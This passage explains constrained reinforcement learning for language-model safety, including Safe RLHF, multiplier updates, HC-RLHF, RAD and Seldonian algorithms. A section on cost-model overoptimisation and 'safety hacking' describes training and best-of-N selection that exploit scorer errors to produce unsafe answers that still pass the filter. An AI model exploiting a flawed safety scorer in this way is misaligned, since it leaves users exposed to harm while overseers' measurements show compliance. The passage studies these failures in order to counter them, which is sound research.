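A language model gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, such a rule for choosing actions is a policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score r(x, y), usually on the assumption that

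P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

When two answers differ by 1 in reward, people prefer the one with the higher reward 73% of the time. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high rewards.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, added a cost model, a network that gives more harmful answers a higher score c(x, y). With c now standing for cost, we write τ for the threshold. The problem is

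maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

where E is the average over prompts and over the model's own answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those answers. It is zero if the model behaves exactly like the reference π_ref, usually a copy saved before this stage, and it grows as the two move apart. The weight β is a fixed penalty.

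The KL term is included because a model trained only to maximise reward starts to write worse text, and it also helps preserve the model's earlier abilities. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) first write the term as a second constraint that limits the divergence, but then enforce it with a fixed β. Dai and colleagues also keep training on the original instruction data alongside the new objective.

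Problems of this kind come from constrained Markov decision processes, which Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that moves through states, chooses an action in each and collects rewards. The constrained version adds costs, and the agent's policy must keep the expected total of each cost below a threshold. A delivery robot might maximise the number of parcels it delivers while keeping its expected number of collisions below a set limit. RLHF usually treats a whole answer as one action, so the total cost is the cost of that answer.

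Dai and colleagues started from the stricter requirement that every answer have a cost of at most zero. No ordinary language model can meet this literally, because such models give every string of words at least a tiny probability. The researchers therefore limited the average cost instead.

Limiting the average cost also requires no proxy constraint, even if each answer's cost is only 0 or 1. A language model chooses its answers at random, so its expected cost changes smoothly with their probabilities, whereas a count of harmful answers from a classifier would have no useful gradient. The program samples answers and adjusts the log-probability of each in proportion to r − λc.

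### The best policy for a given multiplier

If we could choose the probabilities freely, we could write the solution down. For a fixed multiplier λ, define

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r − λc = β log(π_λ/π_ref) + β log Z

Substituting this into the Lagrangian, which is now something to maximise, leaves for each prompt

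β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_λ) + λτ

Only the middle term depends on π. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π_λ. It raises the reference model's probabilities for answers with a high reward and a low cost.

What remains is a function of one variable, the dual problem:

g(λ) = β E[log Z(x)] + λτ, to be minimised over λ ≥ 0

The slope of g is τ minus the average cost under π_λ. Its second derivative is the variance of the cost, averaged over prompts and divided by β, so g is convex. The best λ makes the average cost equal to the limit, or is zero if the model already meets the limit at λ = 0.

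Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often. Answer A has reward 2 and cost 1, and answer B has reward 1 and cost 0. With β = 1, the share of A is sigmoid(1 − λ), which is also the average cost.

| λ | Share of A | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 1.73 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 27% | 1.27 | 0.11 |
| 3.2 | 10% | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 2% | 1.02 | 0.60 |

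Without a constraint, the trained model gives the harmful answer, A, 73% of the time. Limiting this rate to 10% requires λ ≈ 3.2 and lowers the average reward from 1.73 to 1.10. The model still gives A 10% of the time because the limit allows it, and no finite λ reduces the rate to zero.

Because the average cost falls steadily as λ rises, we can find λ by repeatedly halving a range, as in the earlier search for a penalty weight. If we start with a range of 0 to 10, we can locate λ to within 0.01 in about ten steps, without any training runs.

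The objective at the solution is 1.10 − 0.37 = 0.73, which equals g(3.2), so there is no duality gap here. A language model is already randomised, so it can mix A and B in any proportion, as the randomised classifiers did.

When β is above zero, the KL term also gives each λ exactly one best policy. Without it, A and B would tie at λ = 1 and no weight would single out the 10% mixture, as with the straight-line loss earlier. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a constrained problem whose best policy no weighted sum of rewards produces.

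All this assumes that the probabilities can be chosen freely. A real network can't represent every policy, its training problem is not convex in its parameters, and computing Z(x) would require an infeasible sum over all possible answers. Safe RLHF therefore alternates between updating the network and updating the multiplier.

### Safe RLHF

According to Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, the first RLHF systems to address safety trained a single reward model to reflect both usefulness and safety. Later systems trained a separate model for each and either combined the scores or used the safety score as a constraint.

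Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rank the answers to each prompt by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness. The workers also labelled each answer as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. They agreed with one another in 69.0% of cases on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when asked for a single overall preference.

The safe/unsafe labels make zero a meaningful limit on cost. Comparisons between answers determine only differences in cost, so adding 5 to the cost of every answer would fit them equally well. With comparisons alone, a limit of zero would therefore be arbitrary. The cost model's training loss has extra terms that use the labels to push the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below it.

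The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small chat model built on Meta's first LLaMA, and ran three rounds of training. In each round, they collected new answers and judgements, retrained the reward and cost models, and trained the language model with a multiplier. From the second round, they also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the data. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. In human judges' ratings, the final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess.

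We can't credit all of this large improvement to the multiplier. Alpaca-7B was a weak starting point, and three rounds of new data and targeted attacks would probably have helped under any objective. Comparing the multiplier with fixed penalties is a fairer test. Dai and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 on the cost. Very high and very low weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than those of Safe RLHF.

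In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier should do as well as a weight that changes during training, since both lead to the same π_λ. The experiment doesn't show whether the right weight lay between the seven that Dai and colleagues tried, or whether changing the weight helps a network that never reaches the exact optimum.

The method also takes a lot of computation. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that a developer must train a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model.

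### Steadier multipliers

Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps it positive without a projection. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that handle images as well as text, uses the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + α λ J

where J is a moving average of the cost minus its threshold. With α = 0.1 and an excess of 2, a multiplier of 1 rises to 1.22, but a multiplier of 0.1 rises only to 0.102. A multiplier that has become small is therefore slow to recover when violations return.

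Oscillation is a problem here too. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates it with a simple game in which simultaneous updates spiral outwards, as in the earlier problems. The average over all rounds can still approach the solution, but that is little help to a developer who wants to release the last model.

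Li and colleagues adjust each update in anticipation of the next one. For the multiplier, they replace the current gradient gₜ with 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁, which is PI control with ω equal to the dual step size. If the probabilities can be chosen freely, the distance from the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to within a distance of the solution that depends on the errors in each policy update.

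Li and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They applied the new rule only to the multiplier and updated the policy in the ordinary way. The resulting model met the safety limit with a competitive reward, while plain multiplier updates ended with worse safety. But they deliberately chose large step sizes to make plain updates unstable. The test therefore shows that the new rule works with such step sizes, but not whether it improves on a carefully tuned run.

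### Setting the multiplier without retraining

Since the dual problem has only one variable, a developer can solve it without training the language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called LARA, which samples several answers per prompt from the unchanged model, scores them with the reward and cost models, and estimates g(λ) from the scores. The search takes little compute because it uses the same samples for every λ. When a user later asks a question, the system samples N answers and returns the one with the highest r − λc, a method known as best-of-N.

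Best-of-N only approximates the policy for which LARA computes λ. In the example with two answers, λ = 3.2 gives A a score of −1.2 and B a score of 1, so the system returns A only if all N samples are A. This happens 25% of the time with N = 2, which is over the 10% limit, and 6% of the time with N = 4. A developer should therefore test whether the system that users will get meets the limit.

In tests on two models with about three billion parameters each, the calibrated multiplier met the limit. Smaller values violated it, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. On 1,024 test prompts, best-of-N with LARA had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, had the best balance overall.

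That ranking comes from reward and cost models. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers, λ made almost no difference to helpfulness or harmlessness. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini doesn't separate the two properly, since its ratings for them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That is plausible, but it is also possible that raising λ mostly selects answers that score well on cost models without being much safer.

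### A margin for uncertainty

The average cost in training is an estimate from samples. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues add a margin to it in a method called HC-RLHF, which requires

(average cost) + K × (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ

K depends on the sample sizes and the confidence the developer wants. With batches of 64, a safety sample of 4,000 prompts, 90% confidence and the paper's scaling factors, K is about 0.69. In the two-answer example, the model could then give answer A only about 1.5% of the time instead of 10%, and the multiplier would rise from 3.2 to about 5.2. The margin is wide because the program repeatedly checks candidate models on the same data, which makes an overoptimistic estimate likely. The finished model must also pass a test on held-out prompts.

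The researchers compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF by training a three-billion-parameter Llama model with each method and having GPT-4 judge the models' answers to 100 new prompts.

| Quality | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |

The gain in helpfulness is surprising, because a stricter limit can't raise the best attainable value of the objective. Safety may have influenced GPT-4's assessments of helpfulness, as it seems to have influenced GPT-4o-mini's in the LARA tests. But the reward model also scored HC-RLHF's answers higher in 70% of the cases where both answers were safe. The Safe RLHF run probably didn't produce the best model it could have, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the margin.

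HC-RLHF also leaves out the safe/unsafe labels and trains its cost model on comparisons alone. Its default threshold of zero therefore has no fixed meaning, and meeting it with high confidence is only weak evidence of how many answers people would consider harmful.

### When the cost model is wrong

Reward and cost models are both learned approximations of human judgement, and training searches for answers that score well on them. With enough optimisation, it finds answers that score well because of the models' errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this by using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on its labels and measured how the gold-standard score changed as they optimised the second model's score.

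*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) combines several reward models and uses constraints to keep each one in the range where it is a useful guide. Lagrange multipliers set the weights. A later comparison, in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), applies the idea to a single reward model. It first trains without a KL term and plots the reward against a gold-standard score to find where the reward stops being a useful guide. A second run then minimises the KL divergence from the reference model, under the constraint that the reward reaches that point.

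An over-optimised cost model is more dangerous because the multiplier can't correct for its errors. Suppose the example has a third answer, D, which is as harmful as A and has the same reward of 2, but the cost model wrongly gives it a cost of 0. The reference model gives D a probability of 1%, and A and B 49.5% each. The limit on the measured cost is still 0.1.

| | Share of A | Share of D | Measured cost | Harmful answers |
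|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 10% | 4.7% | 0.1 | 14.7% |
| β = 0.25 | 10% | 47% | 0.1 | 57% |

When the KL term is weak, training makes a rare answer that the cost model misjudges into the most common answer, and the measured cost doesn't change. Raising λ would reduce A but not D. Such misjudgements are not rare in practice. The combined cost model of Dai and colleagues gave the wrong safety label to about 14% of test answers.

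Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) measured a similar effect in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. Their system samples N answers, discards those that fail a safety filter and returns the one with the highest reward. They call it safety hacking when the returned answer passes the filter but is unsafe. If 1% of samples are unsafe answers that pass the filter and have a higher reward than any safe answer, the system returns an unsafe answer 63% of the time with N = 100 and 99% with N = 500.

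Their experiment used 714 test prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with 256 answers to each. As N rose from 1 to 256, the share of chosen answers that a separate classifier labelled unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. With a different reward model and the same filter, the share fell to 6.8%. So the danger depends on both the filter's accuracy and which passing answers the reward model scores highest.

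Staying close to a reference model limits the damage. Let κ be the share of unsafe answers among those that the reference model produces and the filter passes. Wachi and colleagues prove that any policy whose answers all pass the filter gives unsafe ones with probability at most

κ + √((C − 1) κ (1 − κ))

where C measures how many times more likely the policy makes its own answers, on average, than the filtered reference does. With κ = 1% and C = 2, the bound is 11%. It doesn't grow with N, but it is loose, and even at C = 1 the original 1% remains.

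Another response is to train against a range of possible scoring rules. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for the policy with the highest worst-case score across a set of rules the developer chooses. Ordinary constrained training is the special case in which the rules differ only in their multipliers, the weights on the constraints. The method protects only against scoring errors that the set includes.

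When researchers use the same cost model to train a language model and to count its safe answers, the count includes any unsafe answers that the language model has learned to give because the cost model wrongly rates them as safe. Ratings from human judges, or at least from a separately trained model, are stronger evidence of safety.

### Rare but severe failures

Even with a perfect cost model, a limit on average cost can allow a few terrible answers. Suppose that out of every 1,000 answers, one model gives 100 with a cost of 1 each, another gives a single answer with a cost of 100, and the rest have zero cost. Both models have an average cost of 0.1, so any limit on the average that allows one also allows the other.

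Safe RLHF makes this worse by giving safe answers negative costs. If 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 99, the average is zero and the model meets the usual limit. Training can even offset a severe failure by further lowering the costs of answers that are already harmless.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs with a method called RAD. RAD sorts the costs of the trained model's answers and the costs of the reference model's answers into two lists, then compares the lists rank by rank. Wherever the reference model's cost is higher, the difference counts as an improvement. The weighted average of these improvements must be at least κ, a threshold unrelated to the κ in the previous formula.

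The weights determine how much each rank counts. Putting all the weight on the worst 1% of answers gives their average cost, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The CVaR is 1 and 10 for the two models above, so a limit on it does distinguish them.

RAD's constraint also has a loophole, because it counts improvements and ignores deteriorations. With equal weights and κ = 10, a model could lower the cost by 11 at 95% of the ranks, raise it by 100 at the worst 5%, and still meet the constraint with a score of 0.95 × 11 = 10.45. The guarantee of lower risk holds in full only if the trained model is no worse at any rank with non-zero weight. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues report that the deteriorations typically shrink towards zero by the end of training.

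They trained a model with three billion parameters under seven weightings and compared each result with Safe RLHF. The table shows four of the weightings. The middle column is the share of safe answers according to the cost model used in training. For the last column, GPT-4o-mini judged which model's answer was less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

| Method | Safe answers | HarmBench: better / worse than Safe RLHF |
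|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 40% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 29% / 25% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30% / 21% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% / 20% |

Power and exponential weights, which emphasise the worst answers without ignoring the others, gave the clearest gains. Equal weights brought no benefit, so comparing whole distributions isn't enough by itself. The differences are modest, and the results varied between the three runs of each method. CVaR's share of wins on HarmBench varied by almost eight percentage points.

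The loss of helpfulness also depended on the weights. According to the reward model, the versions with equal, power and exponential weights were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. The CVaR version was less helpful, and its worst answers had lower costs than Safe RLHF's but its average cost was higher. A developer of a medical chatbot might accept that trade-off, but the lost helpfulness could matter more for a general assistant.

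## Whether a constraint met in training holds on new data

In several of the experiments described so far, models met every limit on the training data but violated some of them on new data. Chance explains part of this gap. Training adds to it by favouring models that happen to do well on the sample.

### Sampling error

Suppose a developer measures the error rate of one fixed model on n people drawn at random from a population. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the measured rate p̂ differs from the true rate p by t or more:

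P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 200 people, the measured rate is within about 10 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence, and with 20,000 people it is within about 1 point. For a limit on one group's error rate, n counts only the members of that group. If the group makes up 1% of a data set of 20,000 people, n is 200.

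The inequality applies only to a model chosen without looking at the sample. Suppose a developer has 100 models, each with a true error rate of 25% in some group, and the limit is 20%. On a sample of 200 people from that group, each model has about a 6% chance of an error rate of 20% or less. If these chances are independent, at least one model will almost certainly pass, even though its true error rate is 25%. Training also uses the sample to choose a model, but from a far larger number of parameter settings.

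A guarantee for a trained model must therefore cover every model that training might have chosen. With K candidates, ln 40 in the formula becomes ln(40K), so 1,000 candidates raise the margin for 200 people from about 10 points to 16. A model with adjustable weights has infinitely many settings, so theorists replace K with a measure of flexibility, such as the VC dimension. This is the largest number of cases that the models in a class can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers with 99 features and an intercept have a VC dimension of 100. For them, a bound that Chamon and colleagues use gives a margin of 23 points with 20,000 examples, compared with 1 point for a fixed model.

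This bound is a worst case. On new data, the linear models in the first Adult experiment missed their limits by less than a point. For a large neural network, the bound usually exceeds 100 points, which makes it useless.

### Probably approximately correct constrained learning

The standard definition of successful learning is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). A class of models is PAC learnable if, for any tolerance ε and any failure probability δ, some training method can bring the expected loss within ε of the best in the class with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough examples. This definition does not include constraints. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) extends it to PACC learning, in which the model must also nearly meet every constraint, as measured on the population.

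Let P* be the lowest expected loss of any model that truly meets the constraints. In the later version by Chamon and colleagues, a trained model must satisfy two conditions with probability at least 1 − δ:

|expected loss − P*| ≤ ε₀ + ε

expected value of gᵢ ≤ cᵢ + ε, for every constraint i

More data can make ε arbitrarily small. The other tolerance, ε₀, reflects the limits of the model class and does not shrink with more data. It appears only in the condition on the loss, so a limited model class can raise the loss but does not increase the allowed constraint violation. The condition bounds the loss from below as well as above because no feasible model can have a loss below P*, so a lower loss is a sign that the model violates a constraint.

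### How constrained ERM can fail

The obvious training method is constrained ERM, which replaces every expected value with a sample average. Chamon and Ribeiro concluded in 2020 that it succeeds whenever ordinary ERM does. A later example by Chamon and colleagues contradicts this. The example has two candidate models, P and Q, and two constraints. τ̄ is the average of the sample's random numbers, each drawn uniformly between −1/2 and 1/2.

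| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| True loss | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| True excess, constraint 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True excess, constraint 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Measured excess, constraint 1 | τ̄ | 0 |
| Measured excess, constraint 2 | −τ̄ | −1 − τ̄ |

Both models are truly feasible and P has half the loss of Q, so P is the right choice. On a sample, however, P's measured excesses are τ̄ and −τ̄, so one of them is positive unless τ̄ is exactly zero, which has probability zero. Constrained ERM therefore rejects P and selects Q. A larger sample brings τ̄ closer to zero but does not change the choice. If each constraint had its own independent sample, P would still look infeasible three times out of four.

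The problem comes from applying an exact limit to a noisy measurement. Loosening both limits slightly would make P acceptable again, but the developer would have to know by how much, and looser limits can also admit models that violate the original limits in the population. Worse, a strict limit can rule out every model on the sample even though some model meets it in the population.

### The bound for training with multipliers

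Chamon and colleagues therefore study the multiplier problem directly. For any fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian on the sample has a lowest value. Let D̂* be the highest that this lowest value can be made by changing the multipliers. Their main theorem states that, with high probability,

|P* − D̂*| ≤ (1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ)

and that some model that minimises the Lagrangian at the best multipliers exceeds each threshold by at most the sampling error for that constraint. The terms in the bound are:

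- ζ, the largest sampling error in the loss or any constraint, over all the models in the class. It typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.
- ν, the distance between the model class and its averages. If we average the outputs of any models in the class, some single model must match the result to within ν on average.
- M, the largest rate at which the loss and the constrained quantities change with the model's output.
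- Δ, the largest sum of the multipliers at the solution of the sample problem and of two related population problems. Since a multiplier is a price, Δ measures how demanding the constraints are.

With M = 1, ν = 0.01, ζ = 0.02 and Δ = 3, the bound is 4 × 0.03 = 0.12. If some model meets every constraint with a margin ξ and the loss ranges from 0 to B, then Δ is at most B/ξ. With a margin of 0.1 and a loss between 0 and 1, Δ could be as large as 10.

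A rich model class makes ν small, which shrinks the duality gap. In the earlier example with classifiers A and B, flipping a coin for each applicant closed the gap by making every point on the line between them available. A sufficiently flexible single model can match the mixture's error rate and selection rates without a coin, by behaving like A on some applicants and like B on others. The theorem requires that no single input has a positive probability, because the model must treat identical applicants the same way. This requirement is unnecessary if the losses are convex in the model's output.

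But a more flexible class also increases ζ, because it can fit more of the noise in the sample. A developer with little data may do better with a simpler model or looser constraints, which lower Δ.

Chamon and colleagues tested their algorithm on the COMPAS reoffending data. They required the predicted rate of reoffending in each racial group to be at most 1 percentage point above the overall rate. On test data, an unconstrained classifier predicted reoffending for 52.2% of African Americans and 38.4% of all defendants. With the constraint, the gap fell from 13.8 points to 1.5. This is half a point over the limit, which is small enough to be due to chance.

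### Whether training finds the good model

The theorem guarantees that a good minimiser exists, but several models may minimise the Lagrangian at the best multipliers, and some may be infeasible. In the earlier problem of minimising −w² subject to w ≤ 1, for instance, w = 0 and w = 3 tie at λ = 3, and only w = 0 is feasible. Chamon and colleagues guarantee near-feasibility for a mixture of all the models from a training run, but their full guarantee, like the theorem about the duality gap, assumes that the program can nearly minimise the Lagrangian in every round.

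Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) prove in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* that if the model class is rich enough, every model that minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers is close to feasible and close to optimal, so no mixture of models is necessary. Their bound on the constraint error shrinks roughly with the square root of ν. A larger network can represent better solutions, and it also reduces the harm from an unlucky choice among models that tie for the minimum.

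The proof requires the loss to be strongly convex and the constraints to be convex and smooth, all as functions of the model's output, so it does not cover limits on selection rates. It also assumes that every expected value is known, so it does not account for sampling error.

They trained a small network on the COMPAS data and required its predictions to change little if a person's recorded gender or race changed. After accuracy had settled, the network violated at least one constraint in 85% of the remaining iterations. These violations were usually small, and the last model did about as well as a random mixture of the models from the run. Giving the network more information and capacity reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten. A developer who uses the last model should therefore check whether it meets the constraints, even after long training.

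### Separate data for the multipliers

When a model has memorised its training data, a constraint checked on that data has no effect because its multiplier falls to zero. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) avoid this by updating the parameters on one half of the data, the training set, and the multipliers on the other half, the validation set. If the model violates the constraint on the validation set, the multiplier rises, however well the model does on the training set.

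The validation set is hard to overfit because it can influence the model only through the multipliers. Suppose we round the multipliers to a grid of allowed values. For each point on the grid, the training set alone determines one model, and the validation set only helps to choose among these models. The number of models depends on the number of constraints and how fine the grid is, not on the size or type of model. With four constraints and 20,000 validation examples, the resulting bound on the sampling error is about 3 points.

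This guarantee requires a solver that always nearly minimises the Lagrangian. A second version of the guarantee allows ordinary gradient steps but requires strongly convex losses. Cotter and colleagues dropped both requirements in their experiments, which used a simple program with simultaneous updates. They compared it with a version that used all the data for both updates, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The table gives the worst violation on test data, in percentage points, and the test error.

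| Data set | Violation, unconstrained | Violation, shared data | Violation, separate data | Error, shared data | Error, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 30.0 | 2.2 | None | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Business matching | 27.8 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Adult income | 7.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

The COMPAS result is the clearest example of the problem the method is meant to solve. Without constraints, the network exceeded the limit by only 0.4 points on the training data, so the multipliers had almost nothing to correct when they shared that data. The network constrained this way had the same test error as the unconstrained one and nearly the same test violation. When the multipliers used separate data, the violation was visible during training and was almost removed.

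On the business-matching task, using separate data made no difference to the test violation. The program failed to meet the constraints even on the validation set, where the worst violation was 4.0 points. Part of the problem was finding any feasible model with so many constraints and so little data.

Using separate data raised the error on the other three tasks by 1.3 to 2.6 points, partly because only half of the examples could be used to fit the parameters. Cotter and colleagues chose oversized networks for Adult and COMPAS so that they would overfit. The benefit of separate data may be smaller for a model whose size suits its data, and in a simulation it was greatest for the largest network.

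### Stricter thresholds

A simpler remedy is to train against a stricter threshold than the real one. If the true error rate may be at most 5%, a developer might require 4% on the sample, leaving a margin of one point for sampling error. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality gives a margin of √(ln 20 / (2n)) at 95% confidence. With 2,000 cases this is 2.7 points, so a model chosen without using those cases would need an error rate of 2.3% or less on them.

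With 200 cases the margin is 8.7 points, and even a model with no errors would fail. Hoeffding's inequality is too cautious here because it doesn't account for the lower variance of rare events. If the true error rate were 1.5% or more, the chance of seeing no errors in 200 cases would be less than 5%. A perfect score on 200 cases is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1.5%. By the same calculation, a developer who wants 95% confidence that a language model gives harmful answers to at most 0.1% of prompts needs about 3,000 random prompts with no harmful answers.

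Two earlier results suggest that a margin can help: the hinge constraints' overshoot on the first Adult test and the safety margin in HC-RLHF. Neither isolates the margin's effect, because both methods also differ from their competitors in other ways.

Stricter thresholds work poorly when a network memorises its data. In the CIFAR-100 pruning experiment, the largest excess gap was about 12 points higher on new images than on the training images. To stay within the 2-point limit on new images, the developer would need a training threshold below zero. A stricter threshold can also leave no feasible model. Models P and Q in the example both meet constraint 1 with no slack, so tightening it by any amount rules out both.

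### Seldonian algorithms

A developer can also train a model by any method and then refuse to use it until it passes a test on data that played no part in its training. Seldonian algorithms make this refusal part of the training method. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, named them after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. If a(D) is the model that algorithm a produces from data D, the requirement is

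P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where g measures the undesirable behaviour and is positive when there is too much of it. The probability is over the random data that the algorithm might receive. As a later account in *Science* by Thomas (2019) and several co-authors explains, this formula sets a goal for the designer of the algorithm, whereas the usual objective sets a goal for the algorithm's output.

A typical Seldonian algorithm works in three steps:

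1. Split the data into a training part and a test part.
2. Use the training part to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Compute an upper confidence limit for g on the test part. If it is at most zero, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The candidate is fixed before the test, so the simple bounds for a single model apply, even to a huge network. Thomas and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality and Student's t-test to compute these bounds. The t-test is less strict. With an error limit of 5% and 2,000 test cases, a model that had a 4% error rate on them would pass with the t-test but fail with Hoeffding's inequality. But the t-test assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, so its guarantee is only approximate.

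The test becomes less reliable if the developer keeps trying new candidates until one passes. If 20 unacceptable models each have an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. After a failed test, the developer therefore needs fresh data or a stricter test.

Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on records of 43,303 university students, predicting each student's average grade over the first three semesters from nine entrance exam scores. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all predicted grades that were, on average, too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions had to keep the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other with a probability of about 95%, and they did.

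The other experiment used a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The Seldonian algorithm adjusted a patient's rule for choosing insulin doses before meals, under the constraint that the new rule must not make dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard learning algorithm often proposed rules that violated this constraint, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm proposed none in 200 trials. It found safe improvements with three to six months of data, and kept the patient's existing rule when it had too little evidence for a change.

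Diabetes treatment suits this method because the existing rule is an acceptable fallback. If the test fails, a company with no earlier model has no model to release and learns only that it lacks evidence for releasing the new one. Thomas and colleagues point out that the method cannot prevent harms that the user did not think to specify.

### Constraints on nearly every case

All the remedies so far concern averages, which can hide rare but severe failures. Several average limits can also hold together even though no single case meets them all. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, instead require

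ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ≤ c for almost every case (x, y)

where "almost every" means with probability one. Chamon and Ribeiro had included such constraints in their 2020 framework, and the newer paper examines when a sample is enough to learn them.

On a sample, each example has its own constraint and therefore its own multiplier:

λₙ ← max(0, λₙ + η_λ (ℓₙ − c))

In effect, training reweights the data towards the cases where the constraint is hardest to meet.

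A solution that meets a constraint on every training example can still violate it on rare cases missing from the sample. Boero and colleagues give the example of choosing a number θ to minimise (θ − 1)² while keeping θ ≤ x for every x that can occur, where x lies between 0 and 1. Since x can be arbitrarily close to 0, the true solution is θ = 0. On a sample, the solution is the smallest x observed. If all values of x are equally likely, the smallest of 1,000 is typically about 0.001, which is close enough. But suppose small values are extremely rare, with the chance of a value below x equal to e^(1 − 1/x). The smallest of 1,000 is then typically about 0.13, and a thousand times as much data only roughly halves this error, to about 0.07.

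In both cases, the solution from 1,000 examples violates the constraint on only about one in a thousand new cases, but the estimate of the loss is wrong. With θ = 0.13, the loss is about 0.76, which no truly feasible choice can achieve.

The problem is visible in the multipliers, where the smallest example has all of the weight and its multiplier grows almost in proportion to the sample size. Boero and colleagues prove that learning is reliable if the multipliers in the population problem are at most some limit γ. The sampling error in the best value found through the multipliers is then at most 2ζ₀ + γζ, where ζ₀ and ζ are the sampling errors for the loss and the constraint.

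If the multipliers have no natural limit, the program can clip them, resetting any multiplier above γ to γ. This amounts to applying the linear penalty described earlier to single cases, so that each case can exceed its limit with a penalty of γ per unit of violation. Clipping tends to relax the constraint for only a few cases.

The penalty γ has to be large for the constraint to stay close to its original meaning. If all values of x are equally likely and the sample is large, the clipped solution of the example is θ = 2/(2 + γ). This solution violates the constraint in 17% of cases when γ = 10 and in 2% when γ = 100.

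Boero and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts whether several language-model agents will solve a coding problem together, given the problem and a plan for solving it. Most of the problems came from the MBPP benchmark and far fewer from HumanEval. The constraint capped the loss on every example. As the theory predicts, the multipliers were larger for the HumanEval examples.

| Change from ordinary ERM, with clipping at γ = 1 | HumanEval | MBPP |
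|---|---|---|
| Test loss | −11.2% | +41.1% |
| Test accuracy | +10.0% | −0.7% |

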